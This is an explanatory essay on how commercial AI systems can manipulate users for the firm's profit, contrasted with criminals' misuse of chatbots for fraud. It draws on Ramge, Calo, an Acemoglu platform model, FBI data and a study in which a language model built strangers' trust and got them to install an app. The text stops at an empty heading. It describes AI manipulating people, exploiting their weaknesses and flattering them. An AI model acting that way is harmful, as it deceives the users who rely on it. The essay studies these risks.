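# How commercial AI systems can manipulate their users, and how this differs from malicious misuse

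## Weak AI and the question of whose interests it serves

Commercial manipulation by AI occurs when a firm's AI system steers its users towards what profits the firm by bypassing or impairing their judgement. The systems involved are ordinary ones that pick the next video, place advertisements, rank hotels and, increasingly, answer questions in conversation. Firms run most of these systems and earn money from things that users may or may not want, such as longer viewing, further purchases or subscriptions they have forgotten to cancel. In malicious misuse, by contrast, a person sets out to do harm and uses an AI system as a tool, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters to pensioners in the style of their bank.

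Popular warnings about AI often fail to distinguish manipulation by commercial systems from malicious misuse, and a victim may lose the same hundred euros to either. In one such warning, the German technology writer Thomas Ramge describes the commercial danger unusually clearly but then partly loses sight of it. He counts the manipulation of individuals among the chief dangers of "weak" AI, a term with a complicated history.

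### What "weak" means

The term "weak AI" comes from the philosopher John Searle, whose paper *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) distinguished two attitudes towards computer simulations of human thinking. According to weak AI, the computer is a very powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers formulate and test hypotheses more rigorously. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program really is a mind. The distinction concerns whether a machine has a mind, not how capable it is. Someone could accept that a program outdid people at every task and still hold the weak AI position, as long as they denied that the program had a mind.

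Engineers and popular writers have since given the term a more practical meaning. The Open University's teaching text *Weak artificial intelligence* quotes Searle, then describes weak AI as an engineering discipline that aims to build useful systems with recognisable, if limited, intelligent behaviour. Ramge (2018), in *Mensch und Maschine*, the German original of his book, also credits Searle. His working definition of weak AI is a computer taking over a task that, until recently, people thought required human thinking, such as processing insurance cases or writing sports reports. He associates strong AI with questions about machines that might surpass people, improve themselves and develop a consciousness or interests of their own, all of which he considers science fiction for now.

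Today's general-purpose models fit this scheme badly. In *The Coming Age of AI* (2019), an interview with his American publisher, The Experiment, Ramge called AI systems "idiot savants", useful experts within narrow specialties. A current chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system that developers train on text to produce text, and the same model can draft a contract, debug a program and discuss its user's marriage. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, a difference that the contrast between weak and strong AI tends to blur. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

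Researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's, already exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence clear, and the philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes its conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and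 that no generally accepted test exists.

Commercial manipulation does not depend on how that dispute ends. The useful part of the "weak AI" idea here is that a system can do damage without taking control of anything. A dating site can favour paying members with little more than a sorting rule. A more capable model may target the sorting better or make the sales pitch more persuasive, but the motive for doing either comes from the firm.

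The way such systems learn explains why. Ramge describes classical programming as people writing their knowledge into the machine as rules, whereas in machine learning they mostly give it goals. During training, the computer works out how to reach a goal from many examples and from feedback on whether it succeeded, and it keeps adjusting in use. For example, a lending program that has approved too many bad loans tightens its criteria for the next applicants. Whoever chooses the goal and the feedback therefore decides what the system gets better at. If the goal is sales, it becomes better at selling, and buyers' later regret affects it only if someone measures that regret and includes it in the feedback. Ramge told The Experiment that his own shopping apps were learning from his data to know him better and "make me buy more stuff".

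### Ramge's three dangers

The English version of Ramge's argument, *Who's Afraid of AI?*, appeared in 2019 as an essay taken from his book of the same name. He begins by setting aside the fear, held by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, that superintelligent machines will seize power. Nobody knows what computers will be able to do in a few hundred years, he writes, and talk of human extinction may distract people from existing dangers. In the German edition he was kinder to the extreme positions, since they at least got people interested in AI. He groups the existing dangers into monopolies over data, manipulation of individuals, and misuse by governments.

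Ramge's account of data monopolies starts with Henry Ford. As Ford sold more cars, each one cost less to make, so he could lower the price and sell still more. Digital platforms added network effects, which make a service more useful the more customers it has. AI adds a feedback loop in which each use of a product yields data that improve it, and the improved product attracts more use. A newcomer without the data can catch up only in exceptional cases. Ramge wants dominant firms to share some of their data because he regards competition among firms and diversity among AI systems as preconditions for dealing with manipulation. He does not explain the link, but a user who distrusts an assistant can do little about it if every alternative is worse or belongs to the same company.

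Ramge calls misuse by governments "perhaps" the greatest of the three. Cameras with face recognition identify a pedestrian who crosses on a red light, and a drone can follow him. Software infers speakers' emotions from their voices and searches chats for subversive ideas, while automated accounts spread political messages that the state has tailored to each recipient. He argues that such oppression could creep in more subtly than soldiers in uniform, because a government can learn from data how to nudge its citizens into the behaviour it wants.

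The danger to individuals lies between these two, and Ramge illustrates it with examples. He predicts that within a few years, people will leave many daily decisions to assistants that learn from data. The assistants will order wine and toilet paper, book business trips and suggest romantic partners. He asks who can guarantee that they will look for the best offer. A dating site may rank an unsuitable person higher because that person bought a premium plan. A self-driving taxi may take a route past an electronics shop because it has information that the passenger wants 3-D glasses, and a billboard may show an advertisement for them just in time for the passenger to ask for a stop. A health app might raise a false alarm to recommend a medication.

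These three cases differ in what might be wrong with them. The health app tells its user something false about her own body, which hardly anyone would defend. The dating site sells some of the places in a list that the user thinks is ranked by suitability, though it need not state anything false. The taxi passenger does want 3-D glasses and may be glad of the stop. If something is wrong there, it is the hidden purpose of the route or the firm's use of what it has learned about him. Philosophers disagree about how to test for manipulation, and which of the three cases count depends on the test used.

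Ramge sums up his examples in one question: "In whose interests is the virtual assistant acting?" For now, he writes, most bots and digital assistants are "salespeople in disguise". Alexa, for example, is Amazon's voice assistant, not an independent firm's tool for searching every online shop for the customer's best deal. He considers this legitimate as long as it is transparent and nobody is secretly taking advantage of the customer. But he worries that this condition will fail as assistants multiply, because people will lose track of who is advising them and often won't care, since the service is so convenient. He holds individuals mainly responsible for how much they hand over to machines, and leaves it to the state and the market to make sure that neutral assistants are available.

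Up to this point, Ramge has traced the danger to a business model. Directly after the pages on dictatorship, however, he writes that for the time being we need not fear AI running amok, but rather "malicious people who misuse it". That does not fit his commercial examples. The owners of a dating site that sells places in its ranking want a second source of income and bear their lonely customers no malice. His headings also reserve the word "misuse" for governments and give the commercial danger a different name.

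Even on a more charitable reading of him, "malicious" is the wrong word, at least for the dating site and the taxi. When The Experiment asked how to guard against misuse of AI by corporations and governments, he replied that governments can guard against "commercial misuse" by regulation, so his "misuse" is broad enough to include firms. He may also have had mainly the state in mind when he wrote of malicious people, since the remark comes straight after his account of digital dictatorship. The mistake matters beyond one essay because it affects what an investigator looks for. An investigator who suspects malicious people looks for offenders and their victims, while one who suspects the business model looks at what a firm has trained its system to maximise, and may find a harmful system in a company where everybody means well.

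### Users, operators and sponsors

Ramge's question can involve three parties. The user receives the recommendation, advertisement or answer. The operator is the firm that runs the AI system and decides what it is built to achieve. A sponsor is a third party that pays the operator to favour its product or message. In the taxi example, the sponsor would presumably be the electronics shop. On the dating site, it is another customer, so a person can be a user in one transaction and a sponsor in the next. Amazon has a stake in what Alexa suggests even without a sponsor, because it sells goods itself. Charging the user a fee does not determine whose interests the operator serves, because a firm can charge the user and a sponsor at once.

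Three kinds of system matter most. A recommender system chooses and orders the items each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. An advertising system decides which users see which paid messages, commonly through an automatic auction that considers the sponsor's bid and the likely response. A chatbot holds a conversation, so it can ask what the user wants, answer objections and adapt its wording. The first two are long established. *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, written when GPT-3 was still new, already lists advertising, recommender systems and home devices such as Alexa among the places where people commonly encounter specialised AI.

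The boundaries between the three are now becoming less distinct. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveys the large platforms' own documentation. OpenAI may place advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for eligible users of its Free and Go plans. Google shows them above, below and in some markets inside its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, and draws them from existing advertising campaigns through its existing auctions. Microsoft delivers advertisements in Copilot Search. Meta states that it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise both the content and the advertisements they see across its platforms, so a conversation with the chatbot can also inform the recommender and the advertising system. The survey describes the common pattern so far as cautious, with clearly labelled sponsored units.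 Such labelling would meet the first half of Ramge's condition, transparency, but it cannot by itself establish the second, that nobody secretly takes advantage of the user.

The interests of an operator can conflict with those of its users. Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on a booking site for travel insurance, and two policies offer identical cover. The first costs €40 and pays the site a commission of €2; the second costs €60 and pays €12. Suppose also that half of all travellers buy the cheaper policy when the assistant recommends it, but only a fifth buy the more expensive one when it is recommended. Each recommendation of the cheaper policy then earns the site an average of 0.5 × €2 = €1.00, and each recommendation of the more expensive one earns 0.2 × €12 = €2.40. An assistant that the site has trained to raise commission will learn to recommend the more expensive policy, even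 though most travellers turn it down and those who buy it pay €20 more for the same cover. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

The calculation changes if customers notice. Suppose every buyer of the expensive policy later discovers the cheaper one and takes future business elsewhere, which costs the site L euros per buyer. Recommending the expensive policy then earns 0.2 × (12 − L) euros, which falls below €1.00 once L exceeds €7. A site that depends on returning customers would then do better to give honest advice, provided it counts the later loss when it trains the system. If only half of the buyers ever find out, the loss for each one who does has to exceed €14 before honest advice earns more. Much of the disagreement about commercial AI is about how often the user's best option differs from the operator's most profitable one, how often users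 find out, and how much it costs the operator when they do.

Some people argue that firms in the booking site's position exploit their users in the ordinary course of business, without wishing to harm them. Others consider fraudsters and other malicious people the greater threat, because they intend to harm their victims and don't depend on repeat customers. Defenders of commercial influence reply that most of it is legitimate persuasion, which people recognise as selling, are free to ignore and often find useful.

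## The view that ordinary commercial AI takes improper advantage of its users

People who believe that commercial AI exploits its users start from cases like the booking site, which can recommend the more expensive policy without anyone there wanting to cheat travellers. They say a firm takes improper advantage of someone when it finds out where her judgement is weak and uses that knowledge to make money. To do so, it needs data about her and control over what she sees, and an ordinary online company has both.

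The argument is older than AI. The American law professor Ryan Calo, in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), traces it to two 1999 articles by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar. They used the term "market manipulation" for the ways firms exploit customers' mental limitations, such as the tendency to see $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. They reasoned that if people depart from their own interests in predictable ways, somebody can profit from it, and firms that refuse to may lose out to firms that do.

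*Phishing for Phools* (Akerlof and Shiller, 2016), by two Nobel laureates in economics, extends this reasoning to markets in general. A "phool" is anyone who falls for a seller's trick, and Akerlof and Shiller count themselves among them. They say they admire the free market, but they argue that if people have a weakness that sellers can exploit for more than the usual profit, "someone will take advantage of it" (quoted in ProMarket, a site about competition).

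Liesl Yearsley felt this pressure at Cognea, which she ran from 2007 to 2014 and whose platform let developers build conversational agents. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she recalls that Cognea could double sales when it wanted to, and could extend conversations from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. This troubled her, so she added rules meant to steer users' behaviour in a good direction. She writes that the giant AI companies "do not have bad intentions" and blames the capital markets, which reward them for traffic and consumption. She gives no data for her figures, and as Cognea's founder she has some reason to remember its product as powerful.

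### Calo's theory of the mediated consumer

The tricks that Hanson and Kysar described usually cost a customer little, perhaps a slightly higher price or an impulse purchase. Calo argues that digital commerce could make such tricks far more effective, because the customer, whom he calls the "mediated consumer", now reaches the market through technology that someone else designed.

When technology mediates between a firm and a user, the firm can record her behaviour, including the pages she read, how long she stayed and what she almost bought. The firm also designs everything she sees, and even small design changes can affect her perception. Researchers made a download seem 11% shorter by redesigning its progress bar. The firm can also choose when to approach her, because it can reach her phone at any hour. US regulators have long treated a similar practice, door-to-door selling, as a special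 case, partly because the customer has no chance to adopt a critical frame of mind before the seller arrives.

Calo then describes how a firm could find and use one person's weak points. Psychologists had identified a few dozen biases by guessing at each one and testing for it in an experiment. A firm can instead search its sales records for occasions when customers acted against their own interests, then wait for the same circumstances to recur. Calo concedes that a firm probably couldn't work out what would be rational for each customer. But it could detect when a customer departs from her usual behaviour in a way that makes the firm money, without needing to know why. If people happened to pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the firm could advertise it then.

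The firm can also get customers to reveal more about themselves. In experiments, people admitted to more cheating and drug use on a website that looked casual, and they answered personal questions more readily when a computer first displayed a fact about itself. Calo suggests that a firm could use one such bias to discover others, a process he calls "disclosure ratcheting".

Finally, the firm can adapt the sales pitch to each customer. When Calo wrote, most targeted advertising tried to match people with products they might want, but researchers were already testing persuasion profiling, which keeps the product the same and varies the argument. A shopper who follows the crowd reads that a toothpaste is a best seller, while one who fears missing out reads "while supplies last", and both statements may be true.

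Calo sees something new in persuasion that is both tailored to the individual and applied to millions of people, which he calls the "systemization of the personal". Shop assistants already size up individual customers, and junk mail already reaches millions, but neither does both. The combination changes who counts as vulnerable, because almost anyone is vulnerable at some moment and a firm might learn to recognise that moment. The law has usually protected particular groups, such as children and the elderly. Calo's example is a company that counts the decisions a customer makes on her phone and approaches her when her willpower is low. Psychologists have since disputed the research behind that example, but his broader point does not depend on it.

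Calo accepts personalisation that serves both the firm and the customer, such as a website that enlarges its text for a reader with poor eyesight. He would have regulators step in only where the firm's incentives clearly diverge from the customer's, as when a florist raises the price for a woman because it knows she has just quarrelled with her spouse. This test is less precise than it looks, because the incentives of buyers and sellers always diverge on price. The woman may also be judging correctly how much the flowers are worth to her that evening. Calo accepts that there will be borderline cases, but replies that courts already handle terms as vague as "undue influence".

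He also admits that he is partly speculating about whether firms would do all this. The early signs he cites include a patent application for advertising designed with the help of behavioural economists, and the trade in "sucker lists" of people analysts have classed as vulnerable. Otherwise he relies mainly on firms' incentives, arguing that the better the techniques work, the more firms will want them.

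Laboratory evidence supports one step of his argument, that software can learn people's weak points from their responses. Petropoulos's *The dark side of artificial intelligence* (2022), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes three experiments from 2020. In one, people repeatedly chose between two boxes to win fake currency. An AI system decided which box held the reward, though each had to hold it equally often, and steered participants to its target box 70% of the time. In another, the system arranged a sequence of symbols so that people pressed a button at the wrong moment, and mistakes rose by almost 25%. These were artificial games with little at stake, and a real shopper can walk away or ask a friend.

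### What the firm knows and the user does not

Critics of commercial AI worry that firms know what a buyer will find hard to resist and how long she will take to notice a bad purchase. Sellers have always known more than buyers about their goods, but someone buying a used car expects the dealer to know its faults, so she can offer less or bring a mechanic. She can't allow for what a firm knows about her if she doesn't know the firm has that knowledge. Petropoulos adds that users often don't know what goal an AI system pursues or how it uses their data, and that this opacity helps manipulation succeed.

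Calo compares the firm to an American estate agent who helps a buyer find a house. The agent knows the buyer's finances and knows more about the seller than the buyer does, but takes a share of a commission that rises with the price. Some jurisdictions therefore require the agent to deal fairly with the buyer. Knowledge alone does not make the relationship improper. A doctor also knows things about a patient that the patient doesn't, but normally has little to gain if the patient chooses badly.

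### When better data harm the user

A platform that can predict a user's mistakes could either help her avoid them or exploit them. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model to find out when exploiting those mistakes would be more profitable.

In the model, a single platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0, and the user learns about it only by using it. A good product never produces bad news, so a single piece of bad news proves that a product is bad. Ordinary bad products produce bad news at a rate γ, but a fraction λ of bad products start out "glossy" and produce none until the gloss wears off. This happens at a rate ρ, so gloss lasts 1/ρ on average. Examples of gloss include the attractive graphics of mobile games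 such as Candy Crush and the early success these games often allow new players.

The user knows that some bad products are glossy. She uses what she sees to update μ, her estimate of the chance that a product is good, by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. As long as no bad news arrives, μ rises. The platform always charges μ, the most she is willing to pay.

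Without AI, the platform knows only what the user knows. It offers the product with the highest μ until bad news arrives, then moves on to the next. With AI, it has learned from similar users which products will start out glossy for this user. She does not realise this, so she infers nothing from the platform's choice of what to offer. Acemoglu and colleagues say her failure to do so could count as a behavioural bias, but they prefer to see it as ordinary ignorance of what platforms can do.

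A platform that knows a product is glossy has two opposing incentives. The product is bad, so bad news will eventually end its sales, which is a reason to offer something better. But until the gloss wears off, the user's confidence can only grow, and the price rises with it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss fades quickly enough (high ρ), better data raise both the platform's profit and the user's expected welfare. When it fades slowly enough (low ρ), profit still rises, but the user's expected welfare falls, as does the sum of the two. The theorems do not cover the values of ρ in between.

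This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model to two months with no discounting of the future. A good product is worth €30 a month to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks product A has a 40% chance of being good and product B a one-in-three chance, so the platform can initially charge €12 for A or €10 for B. A third of bad products are glossy and will seem fine for both months, while the rest visibly fail by the end of the first month.

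Suppose she tries A and has no trouble in the first month. Out of 100 products like A, 40 are good and 60 are bad, and 20 of the bad ones are glossy. The 40 good products and the 20 glossy ones get through the month without trouble, so her estimate that A is good rises to two-thirds and its price to €20. A month without trouble would likewise raise her estimate for B to 60% and its price to €18.

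When B is glossy and A is not, a platform without data offers A first because the user thinks better of it. A platform with data knows that B is worthless but will go undetected. It also knows that A has only an even chance of being good, because non-glossy products like A include 40 good ones and 40 bad ones. If it starts with A, it expects to earn 12 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = €27, because it can still sell B in the second month if A fails. If it starts with B, it earns 10 + 18 = €28.

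| First offer | Platform's expected revenue | User's expected gain or loss | Total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | €27 | +€3 | €30 |
| B | €28 | −€28 | €0 |

The platform offers B, giving up €30 of expected value for one more euro of revenue. The user has paid €28 for something worthless, and at the end of the two months she thinks it is probably good.

If gloss fades within the first month, every bad product fails in time and any survivor sells for its full €30. Selling B first no longer pays, so the platform goes back to selling A first. Data can now help the user. Suppose A is glossy and B is not. A platform without data would start with A, disappoint the user, and collect 12 + 10 = €22. A platform with data starts with B and expects to collect nearly €30, while the user's expected loss falls from about €9 to €4.

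A wider choice of products can leave users worse off. If each product has a one-in-five chance of being bad and glossy, a platform with five products has a 67% chance of offering at least one, and a platform with twenty has a 99% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products lowers the user's welfare when gloss lasts long enough, the platform already has enough products, and the user starts with similar opinions of them all. They do not estimate how long gloss lasts on any real platform, so how often this harm occurs remains unknown from their work.

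### Whether learning and competition would correct the harm

Acemoglu (2021), in *Harms of AI*, had already made manipulation part of a wider argument. He expects the same demand for data to erode people's privacy and give firms with more data an unfair advantage over their rivals. Petropoulos summarises a simpler model from that work, in which a platform detects when a user buys on impulse and advertises poor products to her at those moments. Acemoglu concedes that there is no conclusive evidence that the harms he describes are imminent or substantial. He attributes them to the way AI is used now, which empowers corporations and governments against workers and citizens, rather than to anything inherent in AI, and he warns that competition alone may not contain them.

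Many economists would expect the market to discourage firms from taking advantage of their customers. In *Phools and Their Money*, a sceptical review of Akerlof and Shiller, Kling notes that economists presume an exchange between consenting adults leaves both better off. If it doesn't, the disappointed customer learns from the experience, and a rival has good reason to win her over.

In the model, the user is protected if gloss fades fast, because she then learns quickly enough that a product is bad. She is also protected if she learns what the platform knows. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a user who draws conclusions from the platform's offers could treat anything other than her own favourite as a sign of manipulation. In the example, she would see B offered ahead of A, conclude that B is glossy and refuse to pay for it. But she would also refuse B when the platform was recommending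 it for her own good. She is not protected when gloss lasts and she does not know that the platform can detect it. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people would eventually realise this.

The model has only one platform, so it doesn't show what competition would do, but the example can be extended to include a rival. After a month with B, the user expects €18 of value from it in the second month and only €12 from A. Even if a rival gave A away, the first platform could keep her by cutting the price of B to just under €6. Competition would save her about €12, but she would still choose the worthless product. In *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Acemoglu and his co-authors say it is unclear whether competing platforms would manipulate less, and that the answer may depend on how aware consumers are that they might be manipulated.

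Competition can even make things worse for users when firms compete for someone else's business. Akerlof gave the example of credit-rating agencies in an interview with the IMF (2015). As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business, while the investors who bought the securities still relied on its ratings. The agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities, and the crash came when people found out. A recommendation service that competes for sponsors is in a similar position.

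Users might instead protect themselves with their own AI shopping agents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a market in which consumers let an AI choose products for them. This removes the distortion caused by a product's most eye-catching features, but firms adjust their prices in response, and consumers can still end up worse off. The agent may also have biases of its own. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a platform learns to rank products, and sellers learn to describe them, in ways that exploit these biases. They never communicate, and each pursues only its own profit. If the platform's rankings make the sellers' tricks more effective, together they do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Competition rules written to stop rivals from coordinating do not readily cover this, because a platform and its sellers are not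 rivals.

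## The view that malicious people are the greater danger

Fraudsters have less reason for restraint than firms do, because they plan to disappear and don't need their victims to come back. This is the main argument for Ramge's remark about malicious people.

Fraudsters can also do far more damage to each victim. A firm that wants monthly payments has to leave its customers able to pay, but a fraudster can take everything. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an operation to warn people caught up in ongoing cryptocurrency investment frauds. Agents stopped one victim from selling her house to invest $500,000, and in 2025 they referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention.

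The law does little to deter criminals who work from abroad under false names. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court people online for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. The paper cites an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators.

Fraudsters also gain more than firms do from better deception, because a firm with a decent product could sell some of it honestly. Nobody would knowingly buy a fake investment, so all the income from it depends on how many people the seller can deceive and how much it costs to deceive them.

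### What researchers expected in 2018

The best-known early statement of this view is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which 26 researchers from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and elsewhere wrote after a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They defined malicious use as practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". They also said that researchers studying the social effects of AI had paid more attention to unintentional harms, such as biased algorithms.

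In their main argument about scams, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken the trade-off between scale and effectiveness. Phishing messages trick people into giving up money or information. A fraudster can send the same crude message to millions of people, very few of whom will respond, or research one person and write something she is likely to believe. The tailored version, called spear phishing, works better but takes skilled labour, much of which they expected AI to do.

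Suppose, for illustration, that a tailored letter costs a fraudster €20 in working time and one recipient in 100 falls for it. Finding each victim then costs €2,000, so only fairly wealthy people are worth writing to. If software can produce an equally good letter for 10 cents, finding each victim costs €10, and almost anyone is worth writing to. Calo had seen the same combination of personal tailoring and mass reach in commerce.

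Brundage and colleagues also predicted that fraudsters would no longer need to speak their victims' language, and would use people's online behaviour to estimate who had money and who would pay. Chatbots would win people's trust through long conversations and might eventually pose as someone else in a video call. AI would put more psychological distance between attackers and victims, and people who feel less empathy for their targets may be more willing to harm them. When they wrote, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

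### Evidence of AI-assisted fraud

In the United States, the FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that contained AI-related information, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, and romance and other confidence scams for $19 million. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in trouble.

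These sums are large but make up a small share of all reported losses. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) puts total losses reported to the centre that year at $20.9 billion, so complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of that amount. For romance and confidence scams, the share is about 2%. SecureWorld, a trade publication for security specialists, calls the $893 million a minimum, because victims can report only the AI they recognise.

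The FBI draws a similar conclusion from investment fraud. Total losses exceeded $8 billion, far above the $632 million in complaints that mention AI, and the FBI says this demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't demonstrate that, since it would also exist if most fraudsters didn't use AI. The operation to warn victims of cryptocurrency fraud provides better evidence. Of the 3,780 people whom agents notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being defrauded, and people who miss the fraud probably also miss any AI used in it. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would not show how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI.

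AI companies can see what fraudsters ask their models to do. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam, mainly in Eastern Europe, whose organisers posed as hiring managers from real companies. They used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to make their clumsy English read like a native speaker's. Anthropic's August threat report (2025) includes case studies of a romance-scam bot and of services that supplied synthetic identities.

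Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists scams and fraud among seven areas of harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) says Anthropic banned the accounts and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. One of the article's headings, "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", is close to what Brundage and colleagues had expected for familiar crimes such as phishing. But Anthropic can report only the cases it catches, so its reports show that fraudsters use AI models, but not how often.

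Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to work as scammers. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built up their trust, mostly by following scripts in text chats. All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, for tasks such as translating messages, polishing their tone and drafting replies. None of the 145 described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automating scams, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Syndicates also kept the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, for their most skilled people.

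Gressel and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to find out whether a chatbot could do the trust-building alone. Volunteers, mostly from a university community, agreed to text with two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were human, but one was a language model. Both partners followed the same general plan, drawn from real scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

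Of the 22 people who completed the study, ten (46%) installed the app that the AI partner recommended and four (18%) installed the human partner's. Participants also gave the AI partner higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone) and sent it most of their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another described spending time with it as "almost addictive".

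The result is striking but rests on few people, and ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some participants may simply have preferred the tool. The experiment makes it plausible that a chatbot can win a stranger's trust as well as a briefly trained person can. However, nobody was asked for money, so it gives no estimate of how many people would hand over their savings.

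### How safety frameworks classify manipulation

AI developers have built the concern about malicious people into their safety rules. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, tests its models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm and requires extra safeguards when a model reaches them. In September 2025, it added "harmful manipulation" to the list (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company defines misuse as "threat actors" using a released or stolen model to cause harm.

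Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. The safeguards the company might apply include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, verifying users' identities and moderating their accounts. These are sensible precautions against malicious users, such as a fraudster who signs up under a false name.

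The same assumption affects the tests. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes experiments that simulated misuse by telling a model to manipulate people. Yet it defines harmful manipulation as exploiting people's emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. That definition does not depend on who is responsible, so it would also cover a firm that did this to its own customers.

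Other researchers test whether models refuse harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation when asked. Recent GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic almost never complied. A booking site that wanted help selling its more expensive policy would not need to request anything so extreme.

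The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also places manipulation under malicious use, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes as cases in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm. The report's other two categories of risk are malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning the broader effects of widespread use. But the report also mentions subtler kinds of manipulation, including emotional exploitation and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Neither requires a malicious user. The report also calls for more research on AI systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms, which are mostly commercial.

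Some frameworks classify these risks differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts fraud under "misuse and criminal risks" but places content recommendation and long-term dependence on AI tools among risks that build up gradually. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), hosted by the evaluation organisation METR, lists harmful manipulation as a separate main risk, alongside cyber offence and loss of control. The framework covers models that the developer uses as well as those it sells, which makes it easier to ask what a company does to its own users.

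### What operators do to their own users

Critics object that a search for malicious outsiders can miss harm caused by the firm that runs the system. If the booking site trains its assistant to maximise commission, there is no suspicious account to ban and nobody has broken the site's rules. Google DeepMind considers misuse by insiders, but judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Those measures can stop an employee from defying company policy, but they don't prevent the company from choosing a harmful policy.

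Brundage and colleagues' 2018 study has this difficulty. It is limited to people and organisations that aim to undermine someone else's security, which would exclude the booking site. Yet its examples of threats include media platforms' algorithms that steer users towards or away from content to manipulate their behaviour. A company could do that for advertising revenue without wishing anyone harm.

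Defenders of the frameworks can reply that these documents were never meant to cover everything. Google DeepMind restricts its framework to severe risks and says that Google's other safety practices deal with the rest. Defenders can also argue that operators need less attention from AI safety specialists because other people already watch them. A booking site, for example, has a name, an address and assets, so regulators can fine it, customers can sue it or leave, and journalists can embarrass it. These measures don't work well against a criminal nobody can identify.

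This is a good reason to expect less extreme behaviour from established firms, but like the booking site's reason to be honest, it depends on somebody noticing. Regulators and journalists may find manipulation as hard to spot as customers do when each customer sees a different recommendation and only the firm can compare them all. The law also deters firms only from what it forbids, and recommending a worse but genuine product may be legal.

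The fraud figures therefore cannot show which danger is greater. The FBI's centre collects complaints about crime, and a traveller who pays €20 too much for insurance has no crime to report, even if she finds out. If ten million travellers each overpaid by €20, they would lose €200 million in total, roughly ten times what Americans reported losing to romance and confidence scams involving AI in 2025, though each traveller's loss would be far smaller than the loss of a house.

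## The view that most commercial influence is legitimate persuasion

Defenders of commercial influence see most advertising and recommendation as ordinary persuasion among adults. They doubt that real markets contain many people like the overcharged travellers, and nobody has counted ten million such cases.

### What advertising does for buyers

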